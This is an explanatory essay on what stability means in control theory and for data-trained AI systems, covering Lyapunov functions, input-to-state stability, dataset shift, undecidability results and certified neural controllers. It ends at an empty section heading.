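# What stability means for AI systems learned from data

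## Stability in control theory and the terms needed to discuss learned systems

Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics for keeping machines such as engines, aircraft and chemical reactors close to the behaviour their designers want. One of its central ideas is stability. Roughly, a system is stable if a small disturbance only ever has a small effect. This idea applies only to systems whose condition changes over time according to known equations. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov gave a general mathematical theory of stability for such systems in a thesis he defended in 1892.

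Artificial intelligence researchers often mean something else by stability, and they mostly use the word about systems that learned their behaviour from data. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) observes that control engineers always tie stability to systems that change over time. AI researchers also apply the term to static systems, and mainly mean that predictions hold up when the data change. This disagreement is hard to follow without exact definitions from both fields.

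### State, trajectory and equilibrium

The state of a system is the information that, together with future inputs, determines how the system will behave from now on, regardless of how it reached that state. For a pendulum made of a weight on a rigid rod, the state consists of two numbers, the angle of the rod and the rate at which that angle is changing. The angle alone is not enough to predict the swing, because a weight at the bottom of its arc might be hanging still or moving fast.

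A trajectory is the sequence of states a system passes through over time. An equilibrium is a state that the system never leaves if it starts there and nothing disturbs it. The pendulum has two equilibria, one hanging straight down at rest and the other standing exactly upright at rest.

Physicists usually let time run continuously, but computers work in steps, and the step-by-step version suits learned systems better. Write x[t] for the state at step t and f for the rule that produces the next state:

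x[t+1] = f(x[t])

An equilibrium x\* is then a state that the rule maps to itself, x\* = f(x\*).

### Lyapunov stability and asymptotic stability

The pendulum has two equilibria, hanging and upright. A slight push makes the hanging pendulum swing slightly, but even the gentlest push makes the upright one fall all the way over.

Lyapunov stability makes the difference precise. An equilibrium is stable in this sense if trajectories starting close enough to it stay close to it for ever. In symbols, with |x − x\*| for the distance between a state and the equilibrium:

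for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x[0] − x\*| < δ implies |x[t] − x\*| < ε for all t ≥ 0.

An equilibrium is stable if, for every tolerance ε > 0, however small, there is a distance δ > 0 such that a system starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it at every later step. A hanging pendulum meets this condition, but an upright one does not, because even a thousandth of a degree of tilt grows into a fall.

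Lyapunov stability does not require the system to return to equilibrium. A pendulum without friction keeps swinging to the same height forever, yet its hanging position is stable. An equilibrium x\* is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and x[t] → x\* as t → ∞ for every start close enough to x\*. The hanging position of a pendulum with friction satisfies both conditions.

Returning to an equilibrium is not enough for stability, because a state can first move far away from it. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives an example in which every trajectory, except the one that stays at the origin, converges to a single point on a circle. Motion around the circle runs in only one direction, so a state that starts just past the point, however close, travels the whole way round before approaching it again. A machine that has to stay within limits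 could exceed them during such an excursion, even though it eventually returns.

### Lyapunov functions

Checking the definition directly would mean following infinitely many trajectories forever. Lyapunov's method avoids this by using an idea that comes from energy. If a mechanical system never gains energy and its equilibrium is the state of least energy, then it cannot move far from the equilibrium when it starts with little energy.

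The method replaces energy with any continuous function V of the state that meets the same demands. In discrete time these are:

- V(x\*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state near x\*;
- V(x[t+1]) − V(x[t]) ≤ 0 along every trajectory near x\*.

Such a V is a Lyapunov function, and if one exists the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable.

A one-line system is enough to see it work. Let x[t+1] = 0.5x[t], with its equilibrium at zero, and try V(x) = x². This V is zero at zero and positive everywhere else. One step changes it by

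V(x[t+1]) − V(x[t]) = 0.25x[t]² − x[t]² = −0.75x[t]²,

which is never positive. Starting from 8, the state runs 8, 4, 2, 1 while V runs 64, 16, 4, 1. The calculation covers every starting point at once, and nobody had to solve for the trajectory. It did require the rule f in a form one can substitute into V, which a trained network rarely offers.

It is enough that V never rises along a trajectory, because a trajectory that starts close enough to the equilibrium then stays close to it. Let m be the lowest value of V on a circle of radius ε around the equilibrium. Since V is continuous and zero at the equilibrium, it stays below m inside some smaller circle of radius δ. A trajectory that starts inside the smaller circle cannot cross the larger one, because V would have to rise to at least m. Dahleh and colleagues give this argument for continuous time. In discrete time, a state might jump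 over the larger circle without landing on it, so m is instead the lowest value of V in a band outside that circle, wide enough that no single step from inside can clear it. If f is continuous, such a band exists when the circle is small enough.

For the state to converge to the equilibrium, V must meet a stricter condition: it must fall at every step from every state other than the equilibrium. The system x[t+1] = −x[t] doesn't meet this condition. If it starts at 8, it flips between 8 and −8 forever. V = x² stays constant, so the equilibrium is stable, but the state gets no nearer to it. Under the stricter condition, V must converge to zero. If it levelled off at a positive value, the state would remain in a region where each step lowers V by at least some fixed amount, and enough of those steps would make V negative, which is impossible.

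A suitable V proves stability, but an equilibrium may still be stable if a particular V fails the test. Parisini and Fenu (2021), in *Stability of Discrete-Time Dynamic Systems*, apply two candidates to the same two-variable system. The sum of squares shows only that the equilibrium is stable, while a more elaborate function shows that trajectories also converge. Chen likewise warns in *Lyapunov Stability* that, for nonlinear systems, failure to find a Lyapunov function does not imply instability.

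Parisini and Fenu show that for a linear system, where the next state is a fixed matrix times the current one, solving a single matrix equation determines whether the system is asymptotically stable. No such general method exists for nonlinear systems, which include deep neural networks.

### Systems that are pushed from outside

So far, nothing has disturbed the system after the first nudge. Real machines constantly meet gusts, sensor noise and changing commands. If u[t] is such an outside input, the system becomes x[t+1] = f(x[t], u[t]). We can no longer expect the state to settle at one point, because the next push will move it. A more sensible requirement is that small pushes have small effects.

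Input-to-state stability is the property that the state stays within a bound set by the size of the inputs, once the effect of the starting point has faded. The control theorist Eduardo Sontag introduced it in 1989. For an equilibrium at zero, Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, writes it as

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖u‖),

where ‖u‖ is the largest size the input reaches. The term β grows with the starting distance and shrinks to zero as time passes. The term γ is zero when there is no input and grows with the input.

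Adding a push to the earlier example gives x[t+1] = 0.5x[t] + u[t]. Each push is halved at every later step, so pushes of size at most U can never add up to more than U(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2U. The bound is therefore

|x[t]| ≤ 0.5ᵗ|x[0]| + 2U.

If the state starts at 8 and no push exceeds 0.1 in size, then after ten steps the starting value contributes less than 0.01 to the state, and the state lies within about 0.21 of zero.

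A system that is asymptotically stable without inputs can still have a state that grows without limit under a bounded input. One of Sontag's examples is a continuous-time system whose state x changes at the rate −arctan(x) + u, where u is the input. With no input, the state always returns to zero. But the restoring term never exceeds π/2, about 1.57, in magnitude, so a constant input of 2 makes the state grow without limit. Tests without disturbances would not reveal this problem, even though a modest constant disturbance is enough to cause it.

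Lyapunov functions can also be used to prove input-to-state stability. V may now rise, but only by an amount limited by the input, and it must fall whenever the state is large compared with the input. Sontag and Yuan Wang proved that a continuous-time system is input-to-state stable exactly when such a function exists. Two input-to-state stable systems connected in series form another input-to-state stable system. Connecting them in a feedback loop requires a further condition, that effects do not amplify as they travel around the loop.

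The definition requires only that some β and some γ exist, whatever their values, and Sontag presents this as deliberate. A system can therefore qualify with a bound far too loose for its task. An engineer who has to keep a vehicle in its lane, for example, also needs to know how large the bound is.

### The statistical description of a learned system

A data-based AI system gets its input-output behaviour from data rather than from equations someone wrote down. Its developers usually describe it from the outside, using P(Y|X), the probability of each output Y given the input X. For an image classifier, X is a picture and Y is a label, and P(Y|X) might be 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "cyclist". The notation also covers systems that always return the same output for a given input, since that output then has probability 1.

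Ullrich and colleagues choose this description because it covers very different kinds of AI system. They also use the same symbols for both a relationship in the world, such as how steering angle and speed affect the rate at which a car turns, and the trained model's version of that relationship. The two are worth distinguishing because the relationship in the world can change while the model's version stays as it was at the end of training. Their example is a car near the limit of its grip, where the relationship between inputs and turning rate differs from the one in ordinary driving.

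Dataset shift is the general term for a difference between the data distribution in training and the one in use. Standard learning methods assume that every example, before and after deployment, comes independently from one distribution. In a physical machine, sensor noise, production tolerances and recalibration are enough to break this assumption, and Ullrich and colleagues note that even minor changes in the distribution can have a significant effect.

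The effect of a shift depends on which part of the distribution changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a model of braking distance trained mostly on light cars might be used on heavy ones, which obey the same physics. Ullrich and colleagues consider this case manageable when the input causes the output, because the causal mechanism does not depend on which inputs occur. This seems a little optimistic, since a model can still be wrong about inputs it rarely saw in training, and they acknowledge that finite data can leave the model locally too simple.

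In target shift, the frequencies of the outputs change, which alters P(Y|X) even if each cause still produces the same effects. Suppose a vibration sensor trips on 90% of faulty pumps and 10% of healthy ones. In a plant where 10 pumps in 100 are faulty, it trips on 9 faulty and 9 healthy pumps, so an alarm means a fault half the time. In a plant where 1 pump in 100 is faulty, an alarm from the same sensor means a fault only about 8% of the time. Object recognition also infers a cause (the object) from an effect (the image). Concept shift is a change over time in the input-output relationship itself or in what the labels mean.

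### Measuring how far two distributions differ

To say that a predictive distribution has changed a little or a lot, one needs a number. A common choice is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln[P(y)/Q(y)],

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous outcomes. It is the average, over outcomes that follow P, of how much more probable P makes them than Q does, on a logarithmic scale. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

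For two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same variance σ², the sum collapses to

KL = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2σ²).

Suppose a model predicts the speed of the car ahead as 10 metres per second and a moment later as 12, with a standard deviation σ of 2 both times. The divergence is 2²/(2 × 2²) = 4/8 = 0.5. If σ were 0.5 both times, the same change would give 4/0.5 = 8, sixteen times as much. The divergence therefore depends on the uncertainty in the predictions as well as the size of the change.

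The KL divergence differs from an ordinary distance in two ways. First, KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) are generally different, although they are equal for normal distributions with the same variance. Second, a large divergence between two distributions can be missed if only the small steps between them are measured, because the divergences of the steps can add up to less than the whole. For normal distributions with σ = 2, moving the mean from 10 to 12 and then from 12 to 14 gives a divergence of 0.5 each time, but comparing 10 with 14 directly gives 2.

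### Safety assurance and the place of stability proofs

Safety assurance means producing evidence and an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A flight controller accepted for one aircraft, within certain speeds and loads, is not thereby accepted for other aircraft or beyond those limits. The argument is needed because test results alone do not explain why the system should be safe in untested cases. For AI systems, Ullrich and colleagues define safety over the entire lifecycle, so the evidence must also cover the period after training ends.

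Stability proofs became part of control engineering because feedback, the engineer's main tool, can itself make a system unstable. A governor that corrects an engine's speed too strongly makes the speed swing more and more widely. Hinrichsen and Pritchard (2005), in *Stability Theory*, trace the modern theory to work on governors by James Clerk Maxwell in 1868 and Vyshnegradskiy in 1876, and write that almost all control system designs rest on a stability requirement. The Wright brothers' Flyer was also unstable, and the pilot had to keep correcting it. By 1912 a Curtiss aircraft with Sperry's gyroscopic autopilot could hold level flight while a mechanic walked on the wing. Lyapunov's method drew wide interest only during the Cold War, when engineers found that it worked on aerospace guidance systems that were too nonlinear for other methods.

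A Lyapunov function is useful for assurance because the proof it provides covers every starting state in a region and all later time. Even a thousand hours of flight tests cover only a finite number of trajectories, each of finite length, so they can miss a slow oscillation that would have become dangerous an hour after the test ended. Such a proof is also useful for a chemical plant, where finding the edge of the safe region by experiment could cause an accident.

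The proof is about the equations, so it applies to the machine only as far as they describe it. Engineers therefore test the model as well as the machine. In 1923, for example, G. I. Taylor calculated the point at which the flow between two rotating cylinders would become unstable, then confirmed it by experiment. Hinrichsen and Pritchard recount that the match increased confidence in the equations of fluid flow. If the model and the machine still differ, but by no more than a known amount, an engineer can often treat the difference as another outside disturbance and rely on input-to-state stability.

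## Why the classical definition fails for many learned systems

Lyapunov's definition requires a state that changes over time, an equilibrium, and a distance between states. Proving that a system meets the definition also requires workable equations. A learned system can lack any of these. Without a state or a sensible distance, the definition has no meaning. Without an equilibrium, Lyapunov's definition does not apply, but control theory has a closely related definition that does. Without workable equations, the definition still applies, but we can't prove that the system meets it. If the environment changes so that the equations no longer describe it well, even a valid proof may be of little use.

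### No state

For example, an image classifier whose weights are frozen after training receives a picture, returns a label and stores nothing. Earlier pictures don't affect how it processes later ones, so it has no trajectory that could stay close to anything.

The classical definition counts any frozen classifier as stable. Such a classifier has nothing to record about its past, so it has only one state and never leaves it. This is true even of a classifier that labels every picture "cat" or one that has random weights.

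The classical definition fails for a large part of AI. Ullrich and colleagues write that most AI systems so far have been static learned mappings. They include standard convolutional networks, long the usual choice for images, in this group.

AI researchers can reasonably call systems without dynamics stable or unstable, because they are usually asking about dataset shift. A diagnostic model that predicts equally well in two hospitals is stable in this sense, although it has no trajectory. Ullrich and colleagues want to reserve the word for systems with dynamics, and they consider this more pressing as AI systems gain autonomy and internal memory.

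The different meanings of "stable" can mislead readers of a safety document. A control engineer who reads "the perception module is stable" will expect a guarantee about all later time, but the writer may only have compared the module's accuracy on two datasets.

### No equilibrium

A system can have a state and still lack a resting point. A translator that reads a text word by word is supposed to update its state with each word. A route planner in traffic has to change its plan as the cars around it move, so it would be faulty if it went back to its old plan after every disturbance.

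The small system from the previous section, x[t+1] = 0.5x[t] + u[t], behaves the same way. Its equilibrium is 2 under a constant input of 1 and 6 under a constant input of 3, and it has none if the input keeps changing. Yet the system is well behaved. If two copies start at 8 and 0 and receive the same inputs, the gap between them goes 8, 4, 2, 1, whatever the inputs are, because u cancels when one copy is subtracted from the other.

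Control theorists call this kind of property incremental stability. *Learning Contracting Vector Fields For Stable Imitation Learning* (2018) describes it as trajectories converging towards each other rather than towards a single equilibrium. A tutorial, *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021), builds on the version in which the gap between trajectories shrinks exponentially, but it does not propose dropping Lyapunov's definition.

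The missing equilibrium is the easiest of these gaps to repair, but the resulting property guarantees only that the starting state eventually stops mattering. A translation system could have this property and still translate badly.

### No agreed distance

Suppose a language model rewrites a text repeatedly, with each output becoming the next input. The state is the text, and an equilibrium is a text that the model returns unchanged. Whether that equilibrium is stable depends on how one measures the distance between texts.

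If the distance between two texts is the number of characters changed, any two different texts are at least 1 apart. For δ = ½, the only text within δ of an equilibrium is the equilibrium itself, which never moves. Every equilibrium is therefore stable under the classical definition, whatever the model does to all other texts.

The usual alternative is an embedding, a list of numbers that a second model assigns to a text so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, notes that a loop of this kind runs on the texts themselves, and the embeddings are computed afterwards only for measurement. Embeddings also lie within a narrow cone, so the usual measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, is high even for texts with unrelated meanings. Tacheny corrects for this with a curve fitted to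 human ratings of sentence pairs, but the threshold for "close" still depends on the embedding model, so two engineers using different models could disagree about the same loop. Two texts can also be a small distance apart and still differ in the one way that matters. For example, "give the patient penicillin" and "do not give the patient penicillin" share nearly all their words.

The classical definition is easier to apply to images, because an image is already a list of numbers. For a model that predicts the next video frame from the last one, the choice of distance measure doesn't affect whether the model is Lyapunov stable, because all the standard measures in a space of fixed dimension agree up to a constant factor. But the choice does affect the sizes of δ and ε. For an image made of a million numbers, the Euclidean distance can be up to 1,000 times the largest single change. Neither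 measure matches what a viewer sees. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many numbers but is barely visible, while turning a 3 into an 8 on a distant speed sign changes very few numbers but alters the speed limit shown. The definition still applies to images, but a guarantee that the frame stays within ε may not be useful.

### No usable equations

Ullrich and colleagues describe the step from classical engineering to AI as a move from "mathematically explicit" systems, such as differential equations, to "data-based implicit" ones, such as neural networks. They consider this step notably harder than the earlier move from continuous to discrete time.

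The example of a weight on a spring with a damper helps show why. In the equations, the stiffness of the spring is one number in a known place. If someone fits a stiffer spring, an engineer measures the new stiffness and replaces that number. A network that has learned to predict the same motion has no such number. Its weights mix together the stiffness, the damping and the law of motion, so its developers would have to retrain it on new data, which changes many weights at once.

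Anyone who has the weights of a recurrent network, a network that carries a state from one step to the next, can write out its rule f in full, even though its equations are called implicit. Doing so doesn't help much. Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, studied a trained LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and forgets. It had 228 units and had learned to predict words in English text. With all inputs set to zero, two runs that started within one ten-millionth of each other in each component stayed together for a while and then separated completely, as in a chaotic system. With the same weights but real words as input, runs that started far apart came together after about 70 steps.

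*How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?* (2020) reports no chaos in well-trained networks of the same kinds. The networks fell into repeating cycles when given input and settled at a single point without it. In both papers, the researchers learned how the networks behave by running them. Language modelling has since moved to much larger models, which are no easier to analyse. Tacheny treats a modern language model as a black box and draws conclusions only from its observed behaviour.

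### The undecidability theorem

One might still hope for a program that takes the weights of any network and works out whether it is stable. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, proved that no such program exists, even for very simple recurrent networks. Eduardo Sontag had conjectured the result. The networks have the form

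x[t+1] = σ(Ax[t]),

where A is a square matrix of rational numbers, the network's weights, and σ clips each component to the range from −1 to 1. The theorem concerns global asymptotic stability, the version of asymptotic stability in which every trajectory converges to zero, however far away it starts.

The word "global" is what makes the problem hard. Close to zero the clipping never acts, so the system is linear there and the standard matrix test settles whether it is locally stable. Far from zero something else can happen, as in this network of two units:

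x₁[t+1] = σ(2x₁[t] − 0.8x₂[t])
x₂[t+1] = σ(3x₁[t] − x₂[t])

The state moves from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.12, 0.2), then (0.08, 0.16), then (0.032, 0.08), and on towards zero. From (1, 1) the rule gives (1.2, 2), which σ clips back to (1, 1), so the network stays there forever. One can find such a state by hand with two units, but in a large network it could be anywhere. Looking for fixed points and cycles is not enough to rule out instability, because Blondel and colleagues show that some of these networks are not globally stable even though they have no repeating trajectory apart from zero.

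Their proof turns the stability question into one about computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Hooper had proved in 1966 that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it halts from every configuration. Blondel and colleagues store the two halves of the tape as the digits of two numbers, so that each step of the machine becomes simple arithmetic on those numbers. They then add a component that keeps its value only while the numbers describe a computation that is still running. Otherwise it drops to zero and sets all the other components to zero. The network therefore settles to zero from every start exactly when the machine halts from every configuration. An algorithm that could always decide stability could also answer Hooper's question, which is impossible.

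### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a program that accepts any matrix A, always finishes and is always right, but it does not rule out proving that a particular network is stable. Blondel and colleagues give a procedure that eventually confirms every stable network. It first applies the matrix test near zero, then follows the whole cube of possible states forward one step at a time. If the cube shrinks strictly inside its original boundary, the clipping will never act again, and the linear rule takes every state to zero.

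If a network is stable, the search for a proof of stability ends after finitely many steps. If it is unstable, the search may run forever, and no formula can give a time limit after which it is safe to give up. An engineer who has searched for a month without finding a proof can't tell whether the network is unstable or the proof is just long.

This is less serious for safety assurance because engineers need to prove stability but usually don't need to prove instability. If they can't prove that a network is stable, they can discard it and train another. Restricting the class of networks also helps. If A is symmetric, so that any two units influence each other equally, the matrix test also determines global stability.

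The theorem also reaches networks that control machines. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, used the fact that

σ(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1,

where ReLU, a very common building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU networks can therefore reproduce every system in the theorem, and deciding global stability for a linear machine under a ReLU controller is impossible in general. The same paper nonetheless demonstrates a method for proving stability on particular examples, with up to 50 state variables and networks of up to 30 layers. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) adds a similar negative result for reachability, the question of whether a system under a network's control can ever get to a given set of states.

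Stability can also be impossible to decide in general for systems whose equations are written by hand. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved that no algorithm decides Lyapunov stability for all systems whose equations are polynomials. The proof, obtained with AI systems, confirmed a conjecture of the mathematician Vladimir Arnold, who had posed the question in 1976. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, then proved the corresponding result for global asymptotic stability. Cubic polynomials are enough for undecidability, provided there are enough variables. Both main theorems have computer-checked proofs.

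Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, extended the 2001 theorem to model predictive control, a widely used industrial method in which the controller solves a small optimisation problem at every step. No part of such a controller is trained. Löfberg also notes that the basic method does not by itself make a system stable. Engineers often secure stability by adding elements to the design, such as a constraint on the final predicted state.

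Control engineers have no general test for stability, so they choose designs for which they already have a proof. Ordinary training selects weights for how well they fit the data, regardless of whether anyone can prove anything about them. This difference seems to explain the gap better than the contrast between explicit and implicit systems.

### A changed environment

Suppose a recurrent model estimates a car's braking distance from wheel speed and brake pressure, and its developers have proved that the effect of its starting state always fades. If they trained it in summer, the proof still holds in winter, because it covers every possible sequence of inputs. But the estimates are wrong, because the relationship between the inputs and the braking distance has changed, and that relationship is not part of the model's state.

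One could expand the state to include the road, the weather and the wear on the tyres. Ullrich and colleagues do something similar when they write the rate of change of P(Y|X) as a function F of causal relationships, hidden variables, interventions, context, task, environment and time. But they leave F unspecified, so nobody can substitute it into a Lyapunov function. The equation works better as a checklist for documenting a developer's assumptions, which is one of the uses they propose.

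Input-to-state stability can treat the snow as a disturbance, but it helps most when the system can detect the disturbance and correct for it. A cruise control, for example, measures the loss of speed on a hill and opens the throttle. Ullrich and colleagues remark that control systems can influence their surroundings in this way, while AI systems are mostly exposed to theirs. The braking model outputs a number and receives no feedback when it is wrong. Its inputs on snow may also be no larger than on a dry road, in which case a bound based on input size is the same for both conditions.

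### Learned systems that do have a state

None of this justifies a blanket claim that stability loses its meaning for learned systems. Think of a drone that hovers under the control of a small network. On its own the network is as static as the image classifier: measurements go in and motor commands come out. But the drone has a position, a speed and a tilt, and these form a state. Hovering at a chosen point is an equilibrium, and the distances are in metres and degrees. Korda writes such a system as

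x[t+1] = f(x[t], ψ(x[t])),

where ψ is the network and f describes the machine. Lyapunov's definition applies to this loop without any change, and for particular loops researchers can prove that it holds. They still have to know how well f describes the real drone, but that problem is as old as control engineering.

Recurrent networks have a state even without a machine attached. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, treat them as dynamical systems with a hidden state h, an input x and an update rule φ. They call a network stable if there is a number λ < 1 such that, for all states h and h′ and every input x,

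‖φ(h, x) − φ(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖.

This is a form of incremental stability, so it needs no equilibrium. If λ is 0.9, about half a percent of the original gap is left after 50 steps. In the simplest recurrent networks, the condition holds if the matrix that multiplies the old state shortens every vector, which one can check from the weights. The condition also depends on how distance is measured. For LSTMs, Miller and Hardt could prove that the gap shrinks at every step only when they measured it by its largest component. With Euclidean distance, they could prove only that it shrinks over several steps taken together.

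They also tested how enforcing stability affects performance. They first trained networks on four tasks without constraint, and none of the trained networks met the stability condition. They then retrained them, pulling the weights back into the permitted range after every update. Simple recurrent networks performed about as well with the constraint as without it. On one word-prediction task, their perplexity, a measure of error for which lower is better, was 143.5 with the constraint and 146.7 without. LSTMs modelled Bach chorales equally well with and without the constraint, but on the same word-prediction task it raised their perplexity from 95.7 to 113.2.

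Laurent and von Brecht designed a simplified gated network whose state decays to zero without input, whatever weights training produces, because each step multiplies every component by a factor below one or shrinks it even more. On a standard collection of English text, the network reached a perplexity of 106.3, against 105.1 for an LSTM of the same size.

Miller and Hardt also showed that a network cannot have long-term memory if the influence of every old state fades at a fixed rate. A static network that sees only a fixed number of recent inputs can give nearly the same outputs. An engineer wants this for the drone, because a gust ten seconds ago should no longer affect its flight. It would be a defect in an assistant that has to follow an instruction it received an hour ago.

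## Keeping the classical definition and proving it for the whole control loop

Control theorists who work with learned components mostly keep Lyapunov's definition. They apply it to the whole loop of machine, sensors and controller, as in the hovering drone example. The network is one component of that loop.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares what each way of learning lets an engineer prove about the loop. It lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error without any description of the machine. A drone trained this way may hover very well, but its training gives no proof that it always will. To prove that, an engineer also needs a Lyapunov function, a restricted kind of network, an assumption about the data, or a limit on the network's error.

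### Learning a Lyapunov function

Finding a Lyapunov function by hand is difficult for most nonlinear machines. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao proposed training a neural network to serve as V, along with the controller. Later researchers have kept the basic procedure and made it faster. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, run it like this:

1. A learner samples states and trains V on them. The training penalises V if it is not zero at the equilibrium, not positive at a sampled state, or not falling there.
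2. A verifier searches the whole region, including the gaps between samples, for a state that breaks one of these conditions.
3. If the verifier finds such states, they join the training data and the learner tries again.
4. If the verifier proves that there are none, V is a Lyapunov function and the search ends.

A small system in continuous time shows what a violation looks like. Its two variables change at the rates

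ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₂.

Every trajectory converges to zero, because x₂ decays to zero on its own and x₁ then follows. The function V = x₁² + x₂² changes at the rate 2x₁²(x₂ − 1) − 2x₂², which equals 200 − 8 = 192 at the point (10, 2). Since V rises there, (10, 2) is a counterexample to this V even though the system is stable. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved in 2011 that no polynomial V works everywhere for this system. The function V = ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂² does work, and at (10, 2) it falls at a rate of about 6.

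The verifier's task is harder because it must cover infinitely many states. Yarbrough and colleagues build V from ReLU units, so its graph consists of flat pieces. On a flat piece the lowest value is always at a corner, so checking the corners shows whether V is positive. The slope of V is also constant on each piece, so the only complicated part of the falling condition is the machine's own equations. The verifier computes an upper limit for the rate of change of V over the piece. If the limit is negative, V falls on the whole piece. Otherwise the verifier cuts the piece in two and repeats the calculation.

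For the two-variable system above, an early candidate with eight neurons had 16 pieces, ten of which broke a condition. The V that passed had 73 pieces, and the search took 8.3 seconds. Violations become rarer and harder to find as training goes on. For a robot arm, an early candidate failed on 545 pieces and a late one on a single piece. Yarbrough and colleagues found that last violation in 13 seconds, while a leading general-purpose verifier, which searched the whole region at once, took 53 minutes.

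### The largest certified systems

Two other groups have recently certified neural controllers for larger machines. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) allows for disturbances up to a known size. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) proves that trajectories converge towards each other. This is incremental stability, which doesn't require an equilibrium.

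| System | State variables | Neural controller | Computing time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic spreading among ten sites | 10 | No | 77 seconds | Yarbrough and colleagues |
| Two-joint robot arm | 4 | Yes | 53 minutes | Yarbrough and colleagues |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | Yes | 8 minutes | Wei and colleagues |
| Factory robot arm | 8 | Yes | 9.5 hours | Wei and colleagues |
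| Drone moving in three dimensions | 10 | Yes | 11 minutes | Harapanahalli and colleagues |

The times are only roughly comparable, because those from Wei and colleagues cover just the check that V falls, while the 11 minutes for the ten-variable drone include training the controller.

The number of state variables doesn't reliably predict difficulty. The epidemic model has ten but took far less time than the four-variable arm, whose controller has four layers of 64 neurons. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a V made of flat pieces is co-NP-complete, which means that a counterexample quickly shows the answer is no, but confirming that none exists can take impractically long.

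Each certificate also covers only a stated region. For the two-joint arm, the joints must start within 22.5 degrees of the equilibrium. A trajectory can leave a box even if V falls everywhere inside it, and the proof doesn't apply outside the box. Wei and colleagues therefore find the lowest value of V on the boundary of the box. A trajectory that starts inside with a lower value can't leave, because V would have to rise. For a pendulum, the states trapped this way fill 75% of the box, compared with 29% for the 2019 method. For a cart balancing a pole, they fill only about 5%.

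Harapanahalli and colleagues certify a large region for their drone, extending up to 10 metres from the centre in each direction and covering tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. But they do not prove that the drone stays in the region, and in simulation some trajectories left it before coming back. They also put no limit on the control commands. They guarantee that the gap between two trajectories, under a learned measure of distance, shrinks by about 10% per second as long as both stay well inside the region. This measure can stretch ordinary distance by a factor of up to √50, or about 7, in some directions and not in others. The guarantee alone would therefore allow the gap in ordinary distance to grow sevenfold at first, and it rules out a gap larger than the original only after about 20 seconds.

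### Networks that are stable whatever their weights

Instead of checking a network after training, a designer can choose a form of network that is stable for every possible setting of its weights. A single number shows the trick. The system x[t+1] = ax[t] + u[t] is stable without input if a lies between −1 and 1. Ordinary training might push a outside that range. Suppose the designer writes

a = p / √(1 + p²)

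and trains p instead. Whatever value p takes, a stays between −1 and 1. If p is 3, for example, a is about 0.95. Miller and Hardt pulled the weights of their recurrent networks back into the permitted range after every update, but here there is nothing to pull back.

Recurrent equilibrium networks, which Revay, Wang and Manchester introduced in 2021, apply the same idea to matrices. Leaving out constant terms, such a network has the form

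x[t+1] = Ax[t] + Bw[t] + Cu[t], with w[t] = σ(Dw[t] + Ex[t] + Fu[t]),

where σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. The vector w appears on both sides of its equation, so the network has to solve for a w that reproduces itself at every step, and this is the "equilibrium" in the name. If the matrices satisfy a certain inequality, any two runs with the same inputs converge. The designers express all the matrices through free parameters in such a way that the inequality always holds. Standard training methods can then adjust the parameters without any constraint.

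Such a network is stable on its own, but it can still make a machine unstable. For example, the machine x[t+1] = 0.5x[t] + u[t] settles to zero when u = 0. The controller u = −2x has no memory, so it has no internal state that could grow. Together they give x[t+1] = −1.5x[t], so a state that starts at 1 goes to −1.5, then 2.25, and keeps growing in magnitude.

Control theorists avoid this problem with the Youla parameterisation. The controller uses a model of the machine to predict its next state, then feeds only the difference between the prediction and the measurement into the stable network. If the model is exact, this difference is the outside disturbance, which does not depend on the controller's actions. The network's output therefore does not affect its input, and the network and the machine act as two systems in series. Stable systems in series are stable, so the engineer can train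 the network freely.

If the model is slightly wrong, some feedback returns. Suppose the true factor in the machine above is 0.6 and the model uses 0.5. The difference then includes 0.1 times the previous state. The loop is still stable if the network amplifies its input by less than a factor of 4, because 0.6 + 0.1 × 4 = 1. An engineer who knows the model's largest possible error can also build the corresponding limit on amplification into the network.

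*Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) lists several recent designs with built-in guarantees, including port-Hamiltonian controllers, which track energy so that the loop cannot generate any by itself. It notes that these designs do not carry over directly to large networks of machines that respond to each other with a delay.

### Proving stability from measurements

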